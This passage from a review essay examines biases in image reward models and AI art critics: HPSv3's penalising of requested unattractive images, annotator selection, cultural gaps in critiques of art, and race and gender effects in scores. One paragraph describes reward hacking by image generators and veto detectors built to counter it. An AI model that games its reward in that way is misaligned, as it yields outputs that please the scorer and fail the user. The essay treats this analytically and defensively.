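HPSv3 was right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Among the earlier versions in the series, the older ones did better.

Preference training is the most likely cause. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS started as CLIP-type models and ImageReward started as BLIP, and each scored lower than the kind of model it was based on. If the prompts had been too complicated, BLIP and CLIP should have failed as well. The evidence is less direct for HPSv3, which was built on Qwen2-VL, because the comparison includes no result for Qwen2-VL before preference training. But Qwen2-VL is much newer than BLIP, so it is unlikely to handle these prompts worse.

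PickScore's 85% shows that preference training need not do so much damage. The effect may depend on who made the choices. Ma and colleagues list the source of the labels in each major dataset, and the two best reward models in the table, PickScore and the original HPS, are the two trained on choices by users of image generators. The other four were trained largely on labels from recruited annotators. A user who has just asked for a murky photograph knows that the murk is deliberate, while an annotator who sees someone else's prompt may take it for a fault. These six models also differ in age, size and data, so the pattern is only suggestive. A developer could test this explanation by training the same model on each kind of label.

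### How far to trust the answer key

The right answers in this test came from another AI model, Qwen3-VL, which wrote the second prompts and judged which picture fitted each one better. To check its judgments, Guo and colleagues had 18 people each rate ten items from a set of 40. The model's ratings agreed with theirs at a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Excluding ties, the model made the same choice as people 92.3% of the time.

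That is good agreement, though the sample was small, with four or five raters per item. The researchers also removed pictures that might upset the raters, so the check is least informative about prompts that ask for distressing pictures.

Errors in the key can't explain HPSv3's result if they are unrelated to HPSv3's own errors, because random mistakes push every judge's score towards 50%. If the key is wrong 7.7% of the time, a judge that is really right 36% of the time will score about 38%. The errors matter more for the highest-scoring judges. BLIP agrees with the key more often than people do, so its five-point lead over CLIP may mean little. GPT-5-Chat's 85% is hard to compare with PickScore's result, because the researchers counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as votes for the conventional picture.

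A more serious weakness is that the uglier picture is the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, so a judge that always chose it, whatever the prompt, would score about 90%. That proportion comes from comparing the accuracy figures with F1, a measure Guo and colleagues also report, which gives no credit for correctly choosing the conventional picture.

AUROC corrects for this. It is the chance that a judge favours the requested picture more strongly in a pair where that picture is right than in a pair where it is wrong, so always preferring ugly pictures does not raise a judge's score. PickScore is less impressive on this measure, at 0.713, but BLIP still does best and HPSv3 still does worse than guessing. Future tests should also score each pair against the plain prompt, because a judge that follows briefs will change its choice when the prompt changes.

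### Angry faces

The random mixture of traits makes it hard to tell which ones lower a judge's scores. Guo and colleagues ran a more controlled test for emotion. They used Google's image model Nano Banana to generate a happy picture and then edit it to show anger, fear or sadness, leaving everything else unchanged. Each reward model scored both versions against a prompt that described the negative emotion.

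HPSv3 chose the angry picture 19% of the time, the fearful one 32% and the sad one 44%. For BLIP, the figures were 96%, 79% and 95%. ImageReward was close to chance on anger (55%) and fear (49%) but did better on sadness (77%).

The happy picture was always the original and the other was always an edit, so a judge that scored pictures lower for slight editing damage would seem biased against negative emotion. A tester could rule this out by editing an original angry face into a happy one. Editing damage alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the damage would have to be much worse for anger than for sadness.

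### Blurred photographs

Generated pictures of "bad" photographs may not look much like real ones. Guo and colleagues therefore used AVA, the collection of contest photographs, which has labels for styles such as motion blur and image grain. Photographers chose to enter these pictures in contests, so the blur and grain are probably intentional. AI models searched the collection for suitable pictures, checked each one and wrote two captions for it, one that mentions the style and one that describes only the content. This left 2,928 photographs.

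An image generator made a clean picture from each content-only caption. HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the clean picture against the caption that asked for the style. The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and for extreme exposures, and 13.2 points for pictures that imitate worn or damaged film.

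Part of that gap may come from a general preference for AI-generated images, since every substitute was generated and every original was a photograph. The missing test is a comparison of ordinary, sharp photographs from AVA with generated versions of them. If the sharp photographs also scored several points lower, the bias against blur would be smaller than 5.90.

Guo and colleagues argue that HPSv3's training covers photographs, because its training data includes them as examples of high quality. But those photographs had passed an aesthetic filter, so the data probably contains very few deliberately ruined ones, and hardly any that won a comparison.

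### *The Scream* and ten thousand other paintings

Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a collection of artworks with people's ratings, using AI-written captions. The average score of 5.86 would have put human painting tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's own leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, a little below the average, and many works scored below zero. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73 with a prompt that named Fauvism, the movement it helped to start. Matisse painted it in separate dabs of colour, a technique art historians usually call Divisionism, so the prompt may partly explain the low score.

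These numbers are weaker evidence than the paired tests, because the leaderboard's generators were given different prompts from the captions of these paintings. A fairer test would generate a picture from the caption of *The Scream* and compare its score with the painting's. Better still, a researcher could use the ratings in LAPIS to check whether HPSv3 gives low scores to the paintings that people like least.

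To show that the paintings were not just confusing, Guo and colleagues ran BLIP on them with the same captions. It scored the true pairs 0.996 and shuffled pairs 0.086. These scores show that the captions fit and that BLIP can detect this, but not that HPSv3 can. Distinguishing a painting's own caption from a random one is also an easy task.

### How HPSv3's developers chose its annotators

HPSv3's bias plausibly comes from its training data. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs of images. Prospective annotators then had to give the right answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. This test imposes a standard on annotators, although Ma and colleagues say that they impose no fixed standard because preference is subjective.

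The exam is also strict. A candidate who agrees with the key on 60% of all pairs has about a 5% chance of passing, and one who agrees on 90% has a 96% chance. The artists reached a "convergence rate" of 80%. If that means a typical artist agreed with the key on 80% of pairs, that artist would fail the exam more than a third of the time.

Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair on looks, match to the prompt and overall coherence. The developers required 95% confidence. If that means the share of annotators who chose the same picture, the vote had to be unanimous, because 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%.

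Suppose a prompt asks for a blurred photograph of a station, and 15 annotators compare a blurred picture with a sharp one. Nine prefer the blurred picture because it follows the prompt, and six prefer the sharp one because it looks better. The pair falls below the agreement threshold and is left out of the training data. Pairs in which the prettier picture also fits the prompt are much more likely to pass, so the model gets few examples in which the prompt should outweigh looks. Ma and colleagues present higher agreement among annotators (76.5% on average, against 59.9% in the previous dataset) as a sign of better data, which it probably is for clear-cut faults such as a sixth finger.

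The rule did not apply to all the data. Ma and colleagues also used the choices of Midjourney users, who had written their own prompts but were choosing among four pictures from a commercial image generator known for its polish.

### What happens to a generator trained on such scores

Guo and colleagues also gave the same pairs of prompts to several generators, some of them trained on reward models' scores. They used HPSv3 to measure how far the pictures moved away from conventional beauty, since its bias toward such beauty is useful for this purpose. They scored both pictures in each pair against the plain prompt, and a large drop in score means that the generator did make something less attractive when asked.

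| Generator | Further training | Plain request | Unattractive request | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | – | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | – | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, with PickScore | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Undisclosed | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux is a version of Flux Dev that its developers trained further, mainly on HPSv2.1. When asked for an unattractive picture, it made one that HPSv3 rated higher than Flux Dev's attractive ones. In about 64% of cases, Qwen3-VL rated DanceFlux's picture for the unattractive prompt as fitting that prompt no better than its picture for the plain prompt. DanceFlux also tended to turn requests for sad, angry or frightened people into neutral or happy faces. For showing the requested emotion, BLIP gave its happy faces 0.61 and its angry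 faces 0.27, while Flux Dev got about 0.5 for both. Guo and colleagues note that earlier research had found generators leaning towards negative emotions, so this is not a trait of image generators in general.

Training on PickScore had a milder effect. It made the pictures prettier for both kinds of request but did not significantly reduce the share that fitted the unattractive prompt. This is consistent with the first test, in which PickScore followed the second prompt far more often than HPSv2.1 did.

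### Is a pleasing default good enough?

Guo and colleagues themselves discuss the opposing view that most people want attractive pictures, so a system that favours them serves most of its users. On this view, much of what the researchers call anti-aesthetic is just technical failure. Blur is usually a mistake, and a judge that penalises it will usually be right.

They reply that a lack of clarity is the only trait on their list that could count as a technical flaw, and that even then, photographers use blur to convey motion or mood. A judge that overrides requests, they argue, is like a pineapple sorter that throws out every sour fruit, including the one a customer ordered. They also think that overriding a request implies that the user's taste is wrong and pushes the user towards the majority's.

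A pleasing default is reasonable, but a default applies only when the user hasn't asked for something else. Every prompt in this test specifies an unattractive result, so the default doesn't justify overriding the request. The claim that overriding requests makes users conform is harder to accept, because the experiments measured what models do and didn't track whether users' tastes changed.

The opposing view is stronger as a criticism of the prompts. Few clients would ask for three faults picked at random from a labelling guide, and a judge that fails on such a request might still follow a coherent brief for a bleak documentary photograph. The tests on faces and contest photographs matter because they use requests that people do make.

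Ma and colleagues present HPSv3 as a judge of how well a picture matches its prompt, as well as of how pleasing it is. It therefore can't be defended on the grounds that reward models are only meant to find pleasing images. Guo and colleagues accept that defence of reward models and object to the task instead, which concedes too much in HPSv3's case.

Guo and colleagues find that Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image handle both attractive and unattractive briefs well, which suggests that developers don't have to sacrifice the minority who want unattractive images to serve everyone else. In their figures, Nano Banana's pictures scored about as high as Flux Dev's for plain prompts and far lower than any other generator's for unattractive ones. But a team that generates ten candidates with Nano Banana for an unattractive brief and uses HPSv3 to pick one may still end up with the least faithful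 of the ten.

### Scoring the brief and the looks separately

One remedy is to give the two questions to separate judges, as Xu and colleagues do. Their reward model for following the prompt gives no credit for beauty. If the picture has the wrong objects or the wrong number of them, the model caps the score however good the rest is. Its checklist covers objects, colours, positions and actions, but not blur, gloom or harsh light, which a brief for an unattractive picture is most likely to specify.

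Separate scores let a user see the conflict, but adding them up can still favor the picture that follows the brief less well. Suppose a gloomy picture gets 0.9 for following the brief and 0.2 for looks, while a sunny one gets 0.5 and 0.9. The sunny picture wins by 1.4 to 1.1. DanceFlux shows that this happens in practice, since its training already included a CLIP score for matching the prompt.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, worked on how to combine separate scores. They belong to Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks models by people's blind votes, and they trained a preference model on about five million of those votes. They also used a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions for each prompt, which one AI model writes in advance and another answers for each picture. A second checklist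 penalises unrequested additions, but only where the prompt leaves no room for them. They put all the scores on a common scale before combining them.

They also looked for reward hacking, in which a generator raises its score without making the picture the user wanted. The two recurring patterns in 205 failures of their first trained model were unrequested garbled text and a drift to photorealism when the prompt named another style. For example, a request for a storybook illustration in the manner of Elsa Beskow produced something like a film still. The LAION predictor tends to give realistic pictures higher scores, which could encourage the same drift.

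For each pattern they built a detector that can veto the preference score:

safeguarded preference = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference score on the common scale, where 0 is average, and v is 1 if a detector finds the fault and 0 if not. Suppose the preference scores are 1.5 for the film still and 0.3 for a proper illustration, and their checklist scores are −0.4 and 0.4. Without the veto, the film still's total of 1.1 beats the illustration's 0.7. With the veto, the 1.5 becomes 0, and the film still's total drops to −0.4, below the illustration's. The detector adds nothing to the score of a picture without the fault, so the generator can't gain extra points by optimizing for the detector.

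Ban and colleagues tested each recipe by having an AI judge compare the trained generator's pictures with those of the original, FLUX.2. A generator trained only on preference won 51% of the time. One trained only on the prompt checklist won 37%, so people who want a usable picture can't just discard the score for looks. Training on preference and both checklists raised the win rate to 64%. Adding the vetoes left it almost unchanged at 63%, but the model won more often on faithfulness and clean text. Averaging the weights of these last two models gave 66%. When the researchers instead added the detectors' results as one more score, the model won only 53%. In live votes by people, the averaged model rated 69 points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

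Those gains come from ordinary prompts written by Arena's users. Nobody has published results for this recipe on the prompts that Guo and colleagues wrote, and a veto catches only faults someone has thought to look for. A developer who wants bleak or blurred pictures when the brief asks for them would need another detector for pictures that the generator has brightened or sharpened against the brief. The method used for photorealism would suit this well. It compares the new picture with the original model's picture for the same prompt, in both orders, and checks whether the new one goes further in the unwanted direction.

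### Training on a stated taste

Krea took another route with FLUX.1 Krea. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announces it as an "opinionated" model that avoids the oversaturated "AI look". *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes the Krea team's reasoning. For matters with a right answer, such as anatomy or legible text, they want as much varied data as possible. For taste, they think mixing people's preferences does harm, because a model trained on the choices of one user who loves fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings ends up with a compromise that suits neither. So the team openly trained the model on its own taste.

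Guo and colleagues found that Flux Krea followed unattractive prompts better than the other Flux models they tested. Its pictures dropped by 4.4 points on HPSv3, compared with 3.2 for Flux Dev and 1.1 for DanceFlux, and its angry faces scored 0.65, compared with 0.27 for DanceFlux. Training on a stated taste may not be the reason, because Krea also started from a raw version of the model that had not been through Flux Dev's later training. Guo and colleagues suggest that the raw start or the light training may explain the result. To test whether the stated taste mattered, a developer would have to train the same raw model once on Krea's taste and once on a general preference score.

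Krea's stated taste leans towards photographs that look unprocessed, so a client who wants glossy advertising pictures may be worse off with it. The advantage of stating the taste is that the client can know this in advance.

Krea's next models combine this approach with separate scoring. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues object that aesthetic filters may class a picture as poor because it is blurred, even when the blur is an artistic choice. They use quality scores only to remove extremely bad images from the early training data, never to give high-scoring ones extra weight. They argue that an ugly picture with an accurate caption can be useful, because a model that has learned what a fault looks like can also learn to avoid it. In later training, they use separate rewards for how the image looks, how well it follows the prompt, whether its text is legible and whether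 it has structural errors such as extra fingers. They trained the reward for looks on choices made by Krea's own staff.

Krea 2 also has a component that expands short prompts into detailed ones. During training, this component tended to settle on a single safe style that scored well. Lee and colleagues countered this with a reward for variety among the pictures made from one prompt. When they tried to phase out the reward, the variety quickly disappeared, so they kept the reward until the end of training.

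## Checking the judge on art from several cultures

A brief describes what a picture should do, but it omits much of what a painting means to people who know its tradition, because the first viewers didn't need that explained. A judge without that knowledge can write a fluent critique that misses the point of the work.

A judge may misinterpret a Korean landscape, or it may score Korean landscapes lower than French ones. These problems need different tests, but people often treat evidence of misinterpretation as evidence of lower scoring.

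### Describing a picture and interpreting it

VULCA, a framework for testing AI critiques of art, divides the understanding of a picture into five levels. In *VULCA-Bench*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted these levels from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, whose method moves from recognising objects to decoding symbols and then interpreting the ideas behind them. They use a Chinese ink painting of plum blossoms as their example.

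| Level | What a critic covers | In the plum-blossom painting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visual perception | Colour, line, composition | The picture shows plum blossoms |
| 2. Technical analysis | Medium, materials, craft | The painter used ink wash |
| 3. Cultural symbolism | Motifs and their meanings | The blossoms stand for resilience in adversity |
| 4. Historical context | Period, artist, school | The artist belongs to the "Four Gentlemen" tradition of plant painting |
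| 5. Philosophical aesthetics | Theories and values of art | The work aims at *qiyun shengdong*, or "spirit resonance" |

The first two levels describe the picture and the other three interpret it. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a landscape from China's Yuan dynasty. A model wrote: "Mountains in mist. Ink wash with varying tones." An expert explained that the pine stands for scholarly integrity, that the composition follows the dry brushwork of the painter Ni Zan, and that the empty space reflects a Daoist idea of emptiness. The model's critique is accurate but would fit thousands of other paintings.

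In *VULCA-Bench*, five models wrote critiques of 336 works, 48 from each of seven traditions. For each tradition, specialists had listed 25 to 30 topics that a good critic might cover, and a program searched the critiques for related keywords. The models covered 78% to 89% of the topics on the two descriptive levels but only 41% to 58% on the interpretive ones. The drop was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 31 percentage points, and largest for GPT-4o, at 40.

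Some fall is normal. The experts' own critiques covered at least 93% of the descriptive topics and 70% to 89% of the interpretive ones.

The keyword lists are also a problem. In a separate experiment with only Chinese and Western works, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered more than 99% of all topics, which is too high to allow a fall of 30 or 40 points. Yu and colleagues explain that the keyword lists for these two traditions are well established, while those for the others contain fewer synonyms. If that is right, part of the fall comes from missing synonyms rather than weaker critiques. The direction of the result is plausible, but the size of the fall is unreliable.

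A keyword search can also overrate a critique by giving credit for a term that the critique never connects to the picture. GPT-4o wrote that a Song dynasty landscape scroll "embodies" *qiyun shengdong*, then used the term again without pointing to anything in the picture. An expert pointed to the layered mist, the varied brushstrokes and the areas left blank.

Other errors were factual. Gemini 2.5 Pro misidentified a Persian miniature as a Mughal one with Hindu mythological elements, although the painting had Persian-style inscriptions and no Hindu deities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a Dutch market scene from the 1560s as a meditation on death in a seventeenth-century style. The Dutch painting is Western, so these mistakes aren't confined to non-Western art.

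### The gap between Western and other works

To compare traditions, Yu and colleagues replaced the keyword search with an AI judge. Fifteen models wrote critiques, in Chinese and English, of 294 works: 50 each from the Chinese, Western, Islamic and Indian traditions, 48 Korean and 46 Japanese. The six traditions had 165 topics in total, from Chinese texture strokes to *rasa*, an Indian theory of aesthetic emotion. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, read each critique alongside an expert's critique of the same work and scored it from 1 to 5 on coverage, fit with the culture, depth, factual accuracy and writing quality. The researchers averaged the five scores and adjusted the result to match human ratings.

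On a five-point scale, critiques of Chinese works scored 0.17 points lower on average than critiques of Western ones, and 11 of the 15 models did better on Western art. The scores had a narrow spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the gap was about 0.65 standard deviations. This is reported as a Cohen's d of −0.65, which is negative because the Chinese works scored lower.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen critique of a Western work would score higher than a randomly chosen critique of a Chinese work about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

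The other traditions did worse than the Chinese one. Islamic art had the largest gap, at 0.38 points. Of 321 low-scoring critiques, 34% were about Korean works and 3% about Western ones. Since each model wrote about every work, roughly one in seven critiques of Korean works scored low, compared with about one in eighty for Western works.

All these scores are for writing about art. The judge didn't rate the paintings, and the researchers didn't ask the models which ones they preferred. A model could praise a Persian miniature and still lose marks for calling it Mughal. The study therefore can't show that models like Western art more.

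The scores do suggest that the models have more knowledge of Western art. The largest gap was in factual accuracy, where commentary on Chinese works scored 3.28 and commentary on Western works 3.67. The smallest was in writing quality, at 4.22 and 4.34. A museum visitor with an AI guide would have trouble noticing the difference in accuracy, because the less accurate commentary reads almost as well.

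### How well the gap holds up

Claude Opus 4.5 judged every critique, including its own. It placed itself level with GPT-5 in the middle of the ranking, so it didn't obviously favour itself. Yu and colleagues also cite a score 0.53 points lower for its own work as evidence of its impartiality, but that number matches a figure in their appendix for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

The choice of judge matters more for the cultural result. In a sample of 150 critiques, the gap between Chinese and Western works was 0.21 points when Claude scored them and 0.01 when GPT-5 did. The researchers point out that GPT-5 did not contradict Claude, since neither judge put Chinese works ahead, but a gap of 0.01 hardly supports the finding either.

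The gap may also be closing. The four models without a Western advantage were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all newer than GPT-4o, which had the largest gap at 0.52 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on Western works by 0.34 points, while Gemini 3 Pro did better on Chinese works by 0.20. But each model wrote about only 50 Chinese and 50 Western works, so the figures for individual models may not be stable. The tests date from November 2025, and developers have since replaced most of these models.

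In the wider collection behind the study, 4,270 of the 6,695 pairs of works and critiques are Western. This matters less because the 294 works in the test were spread almost evenly across cultures. But the imbalance does affect the adjustment to human ratings, which made the scores for Islamic and Indian works less accurate.

Those human ratings are not very reliable. The raters' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.39 overall, with 0.52 on the descriptive levels and 0.35 on the interpretive ones. Random disagreement wouldn't create a gap between cultures, but it makes small differences between models hard to trust. The low agreement also raises the question of whether one expert's critique should be the standard for a work that another expert would read differently.

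The choice of languages probably helped Chinese art. A model could use Chinese terms for Chinese ideas, but had to translate Japanese, Persian and Sanskrit terms or write them in Roman letters. So language can't easily explain why Western works did better than Chinese ones, though it may explain part of the larger gaps for the other traditions.

Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the traditions differ in genre and in how much museums have recorded about each work. They recommend matching works on both as a next step, which would make the comparison fairer. Until then, these differences could explain part of the gap.

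### What experts on one series of paintings wrote about

For an earlier study, *A Structured Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing Interpretive Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Yu, Ruiz-Dolz and Yi (2025) collected 163 commentaries by nine art historians on the "Twelve Months", a series of Chinese court paintings by Giuseppe Castiglione. They used a text classifier to estimate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each commentary dealt with a given subject, and did the same for critiques by four models.

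The historians wrote a lot about historical context (0.68) and symbolism (0.66) but little about brushwork (0.20). Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small Chinese model, scored about the same on historical context, higher on symbolism, and 0.94 on brushwork. Llama 4 Scout had a similar profile. On this evidence, at least some models discuss symbolism and history but emphasize technique much more than these experts did, perhaps because general writing on Chinese painting so often praises brushwork.

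The researchers then gave the models background knowledge and asked them to write as a particular critic, such as the Song dynasty poet Su Shi or the Victorian critic John Ruskin. Qwen's score for "profound insight" rose from 0.31 to 0.61, and its best combination of critic and background knowledge matched the experts' average of 9.2 out of 10.

This doesn't show that a small model is as good as nine art historians, because the classifier detects what a text sounds like and can't check whether a claim about a painting is true. It also gave the historians only 0.09 for "clear logic". Yu and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear reasoning in Chinese art writing, but it could equally mean that the classifier handles such writing badly.

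### Whether judges prefer Western pictures

A test of preference needs a judge that rates the pictures themselves and people from more than one culture to compare it with. Taylor and colleagues collected the LAION predictor's museum scores, which meet the first requirement but not the second.

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, though it uses pictures of food, fashion and architecture instead of art. The researchers generated 313 pairs of images, each showing an American and a Chinese version of the same subject, such as a celebratory meal, with similar lighting and composition. Five American and five Chinese raters scored each image from 1 to 5 on a question of judgment, as did six models, three from each country.

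The raters largely agreed within each group, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated. On average, the American raters scored the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, while the Chinese raters scored the Chinese images 0.85 points higher. The models scored the American images only 0.16 points higher, a much smaller gap than in either group of people.

Yet when the two groups disagreed about the Chinese images, the models' ratings were on average 0.94 points away from the Chinese raters' and 1.83 points away from the Americans'. Lee and colleagues trace much of this difference to the models' tendency to give high ratings, rather than to a closer match with Chinese taste. Only 6% to 16% of the models' ratings were a 1 or a 2.

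Suppose American raters give a picture of a packed meal from a Chinese convenience store a 2, and Chinese raters, who associate such shops with fresh food, give it a 4. A judge that gives every picture a 4 will agree perfectly with the Chinese raters here, even though its score has nothing to do with either culture. Which culture the judge appears to favor depends on the pictures in the test. With enough American pictures that American raters liked and Chinese raters disliked, the same judge would look pro-American.

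Generosity didn't fully explain the models' ratings. The researchers placed those ratings on a scale from −1 (matching the Chinese raters) to +1 (matching the American raters). For Chinese images, the models averaged −0.35. Asking them to answer as an American raised the average only to −0.20, and writing the prompt in Chinese or English made hardly any difference. Showing the models five rated examples beforehand moved their ratings further towards the Chinese raters', even when Americans had rated the examples.

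Each country had only five raters, all of whom knew both cultures well, so the groups were small and probably unusual. Raters who knew only their own culture might well have disagreed more. The researchers repeated the test with 30 pairs of real photographs and found the same pattern, but weaker.

An older study of actual art points the other way. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, used a collection in which English and Chinese speakers had named the emotion that the same artworks gave them. They were most interested in works that one group found pleasant and the other unpleasant. They measured bias as a ratio:

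Western bias = accuracy against Western labels / accuracy against East Asian labels

A model that matched 60% of the English speakers' labels and 40% of the Chinese speakers' would have a bias score of 1.5, and one that matched both groups equally would score 1. Nearly every model tested had a Western bias, and prompting in Chinese did not reliably reduce it.

Ananthram and colleagues then built models that differed in only a few respects, including the underlying language model. One language model was trained mostly on English text and the other on a mixture of English and Chinese. The mixture reduced the bias even when the prompts were in English, and prompting in Chinese worked much better with the model trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that some of the bias comes from the training text.

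These results conflict less than they seem to. The 2024 study tested whose emotional reactions a model predicts, not whose art it prefers. Generous ratings can't raise a model's score on that task, which involves choosing between emotions such as fear and awe. The study's models were also several generations older, and most of its artworks were by Western artists.

*Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion about raters. It collected over 65,000 image annotations and found that human preferences vary notably by region in ways that common automated scores do not capture. Nobody has yet published the test that would settle the question for art, in which current AI judges and raters from several traditions all score matched works from those traditions.

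### When a judge rewards stereotypes

A judge can also favour another culture's pictures for a bad reason. *Culture in Action* (2025) describes the case of "elephant, ant, man", an Indonesian hand game similar to rock-paper-scissors. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, gave a higher score to a picture containing actual elephants than to a more faithful one. Across the study, scores of this kind rose as pictures became more exaggerated, while people judged them less faithful.

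Rewarding pictures that "look Japanese" or "look Nigerian" to correct a Western bias could teach a generator to add more temples and costumes to every scene. *Culture in Action* proposes separate scores for how many of the right cultural elements appear, how many are wrong and how many are overdone.

A culturally accurate image often needs elements that the prompt doesn't mention, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. *CulturalFrames* (2025) collected 10,911 annotations from people in ten countries on generated images, and distinguished what the prompt requested from what viewers expected without it being stated. Existing automated scores had little relation to the annotators' judgments of cultural fit.

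### Giving the judge local knowledge

The most direct remedy is to let people who know a tradition define what a good critique of it covers. *VULCA-Bench* used specialists with at least ten years in their field and gave each tradition its own vocabulary, so a critique of an Indian miniature can score well without discussing perspective and shading. But very few people may end up defining a tradition. One scholar wrote the Korean critiques and another reviewed them.

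A developer can also show the judge an expert's critique of the same work. Yu and colleagues found that this made the judge stricter, lowering the average score from 3.48 to 3.26. A reference from the wrong culture lowered it to 2.14. They argue that the judge uses references as a standard and doesn't simply match text. But a drop of more than a point shows that it relies heavily on them, so it could mark down a sound interpretation that the expert didn't mention. Two or three references by critics who disagree would reduce that risk.

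Putting expert critiques in the prompt of the model that writes can reduce its measured topic coverage. In *VULCA-Bench*, three examples cut DeepSeek-VL2's coverage from 98.5% to 57.8% and GPT-4o's from 99.8% to 84.3%, while two Claude models hardly changed. Since the measure counts keywords, the critiques may have become narrower without becoming worse. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that good examples will help.

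Another option is to train a judge on local people's choices. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) trained a small reward model on pairs of images from *CulturalFrames*. The model is designed to recheck fine visual detail before giving a score, because the only mistake in a picture of a Chinese family dinner may be the forks on the table. In 83.5% of pairs, it picked the image that annotators preferred, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o.

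The comparison favours the new model because it trained on about 70% of the same collection, while GPT-4o had no such training. Chang and Chen also removed the roughly 9% of pairs with close human scores, the pairs most likely to involve real differences of taste. Their result shows that a judge can learn these annotators' expectations, but showing more than that would require a test on new countries. *HanMoVLM* (2026) narrows the task further with a model made for expert-level evaluation of Chinese painting.

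Whichever judge a developer uses, an overall average can hide its failures. Suppose an AI museum guide scores 4.2 on Western works and 3.4 on Islamic ones, and 90% of the test works are Western. Its average is 4.12, so close to the Western score that the weakness on Islamic works doesn't show. Reporting the score and number of works for each tradition would reveal the problem. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend that developers report how closely a judge matches each group of raters, instead of giving one figure for all of them.

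### Whether national traditions are the right categories

All of these remedies sort art or people crudely into cultures. *CulturalFrames* recruited annotators by country and acknowledges that this may oversimplify cultural identity. Chang and Chen treat a country as a setting for a prompt rather than a culture with one correct look, and allow that several versions of a scene may be plausible there.

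VULCA's cultural categories are broad, and some overlap. "Western" ranges from a Dutch market scene to an Impressionist landscape, while "Islamic" includes Persian, Ottoman and Central Asian painting. Mughal art appears in the topic lists for both Islamic and Indian art. The 2025 study's benchmark for Chinese art criticism used only paintings by Castiglione, an Italian who combined European and Chinese methods. A judge that marked his work down for departing from Chinese convention would penalise what makes it distinctive.

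Broad categories are good enough to detect a large gap. If a judge does badly on Korean art as a whole, a curator in Seoul needs to know that, even though court portraits and folk paintings have little in common. Categories cause trouble when they also set the standard, so that every Japanese work, even a loud and crowded print of warriors, has to show *wabi-sabi*, the beauty of imperfection. A better record would list the period, school, medium and purpose of each work, and let a work belong to more than one tradition. The curator could then check whether the judge does badly on Korean art in general or only on, say, folk painting, and choose experts to match.

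## Checking scores of pictures of people for race, gender and skin tone

A judge's score for a portrait may depend on the photograph or on the person in it. Captions can't separate the two, which is why the caption counts for women and LGBTQ+ people revealed so little about the LAION predictor. Two kinds of experiment separate them better. One compares pictures of different people that are otherwise as alike as possible, and the other lightens or darkens the skin of one face and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The first kind shows strong racial bias, while the second shows little sign of a preference for lighter or darker skin, so the results seem at first to conflict.

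### Matched sets of people

Abdel Magid and colleagues used three collections of artificial pictures arranged in matched sets. A set might show the same kind of portrait once for each combination of race and gender. A reward model scored every picture in the set against one prompt, such as "a photo of a friendly person". They then ranked the pictures in each set by score and averaged each group's rank over many sets.

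HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt asked for a dishonest person. These models therefore weren't just associating White faces with flattering words. VQAScore scores a picture by the probability that an AI model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. Its rankings came closer to that association, placing pictures of White people above those of Black people for flattering prompts and below them for unflattering ones.

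Average ranks show how consistent an order is but not how large the gaps between scores are. A face that comes first in every set has the same average rank whether it leads by a thousandth of a point or by a wide margin.

For prompts that name a job, the gap between men's and women's scores tended to follow American employment figures. Men's faces scored higher for every job that mostly men do. Women's faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly women do, though men's scored higher for many of them. The effect was weaker in pictures that showed uniforms and workplaces, probably because those details already matched the job.

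Matched pictures never differ only in race or gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues mention earrings, facial hair and small changes in the background, any of which could change a score. The choice of pictures and prompts matters too. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) show this with a different test in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. They used the image generator Flux to make 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, such as a Latino woman baking, and scored the pictures against prompts that left out the trait they were testing.

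On these pictures, HPSv2.0 scored pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than pictures of women, while the newer HPSv2.1 scored women 0.10 standard deviations higher. The differences between ethnic groups were small, and both versions scored pictures of White people slightly below average. HPS therefore doesn't always rank White people first, and reports of bias in a reward model should name the version, the pictures and the prompts.

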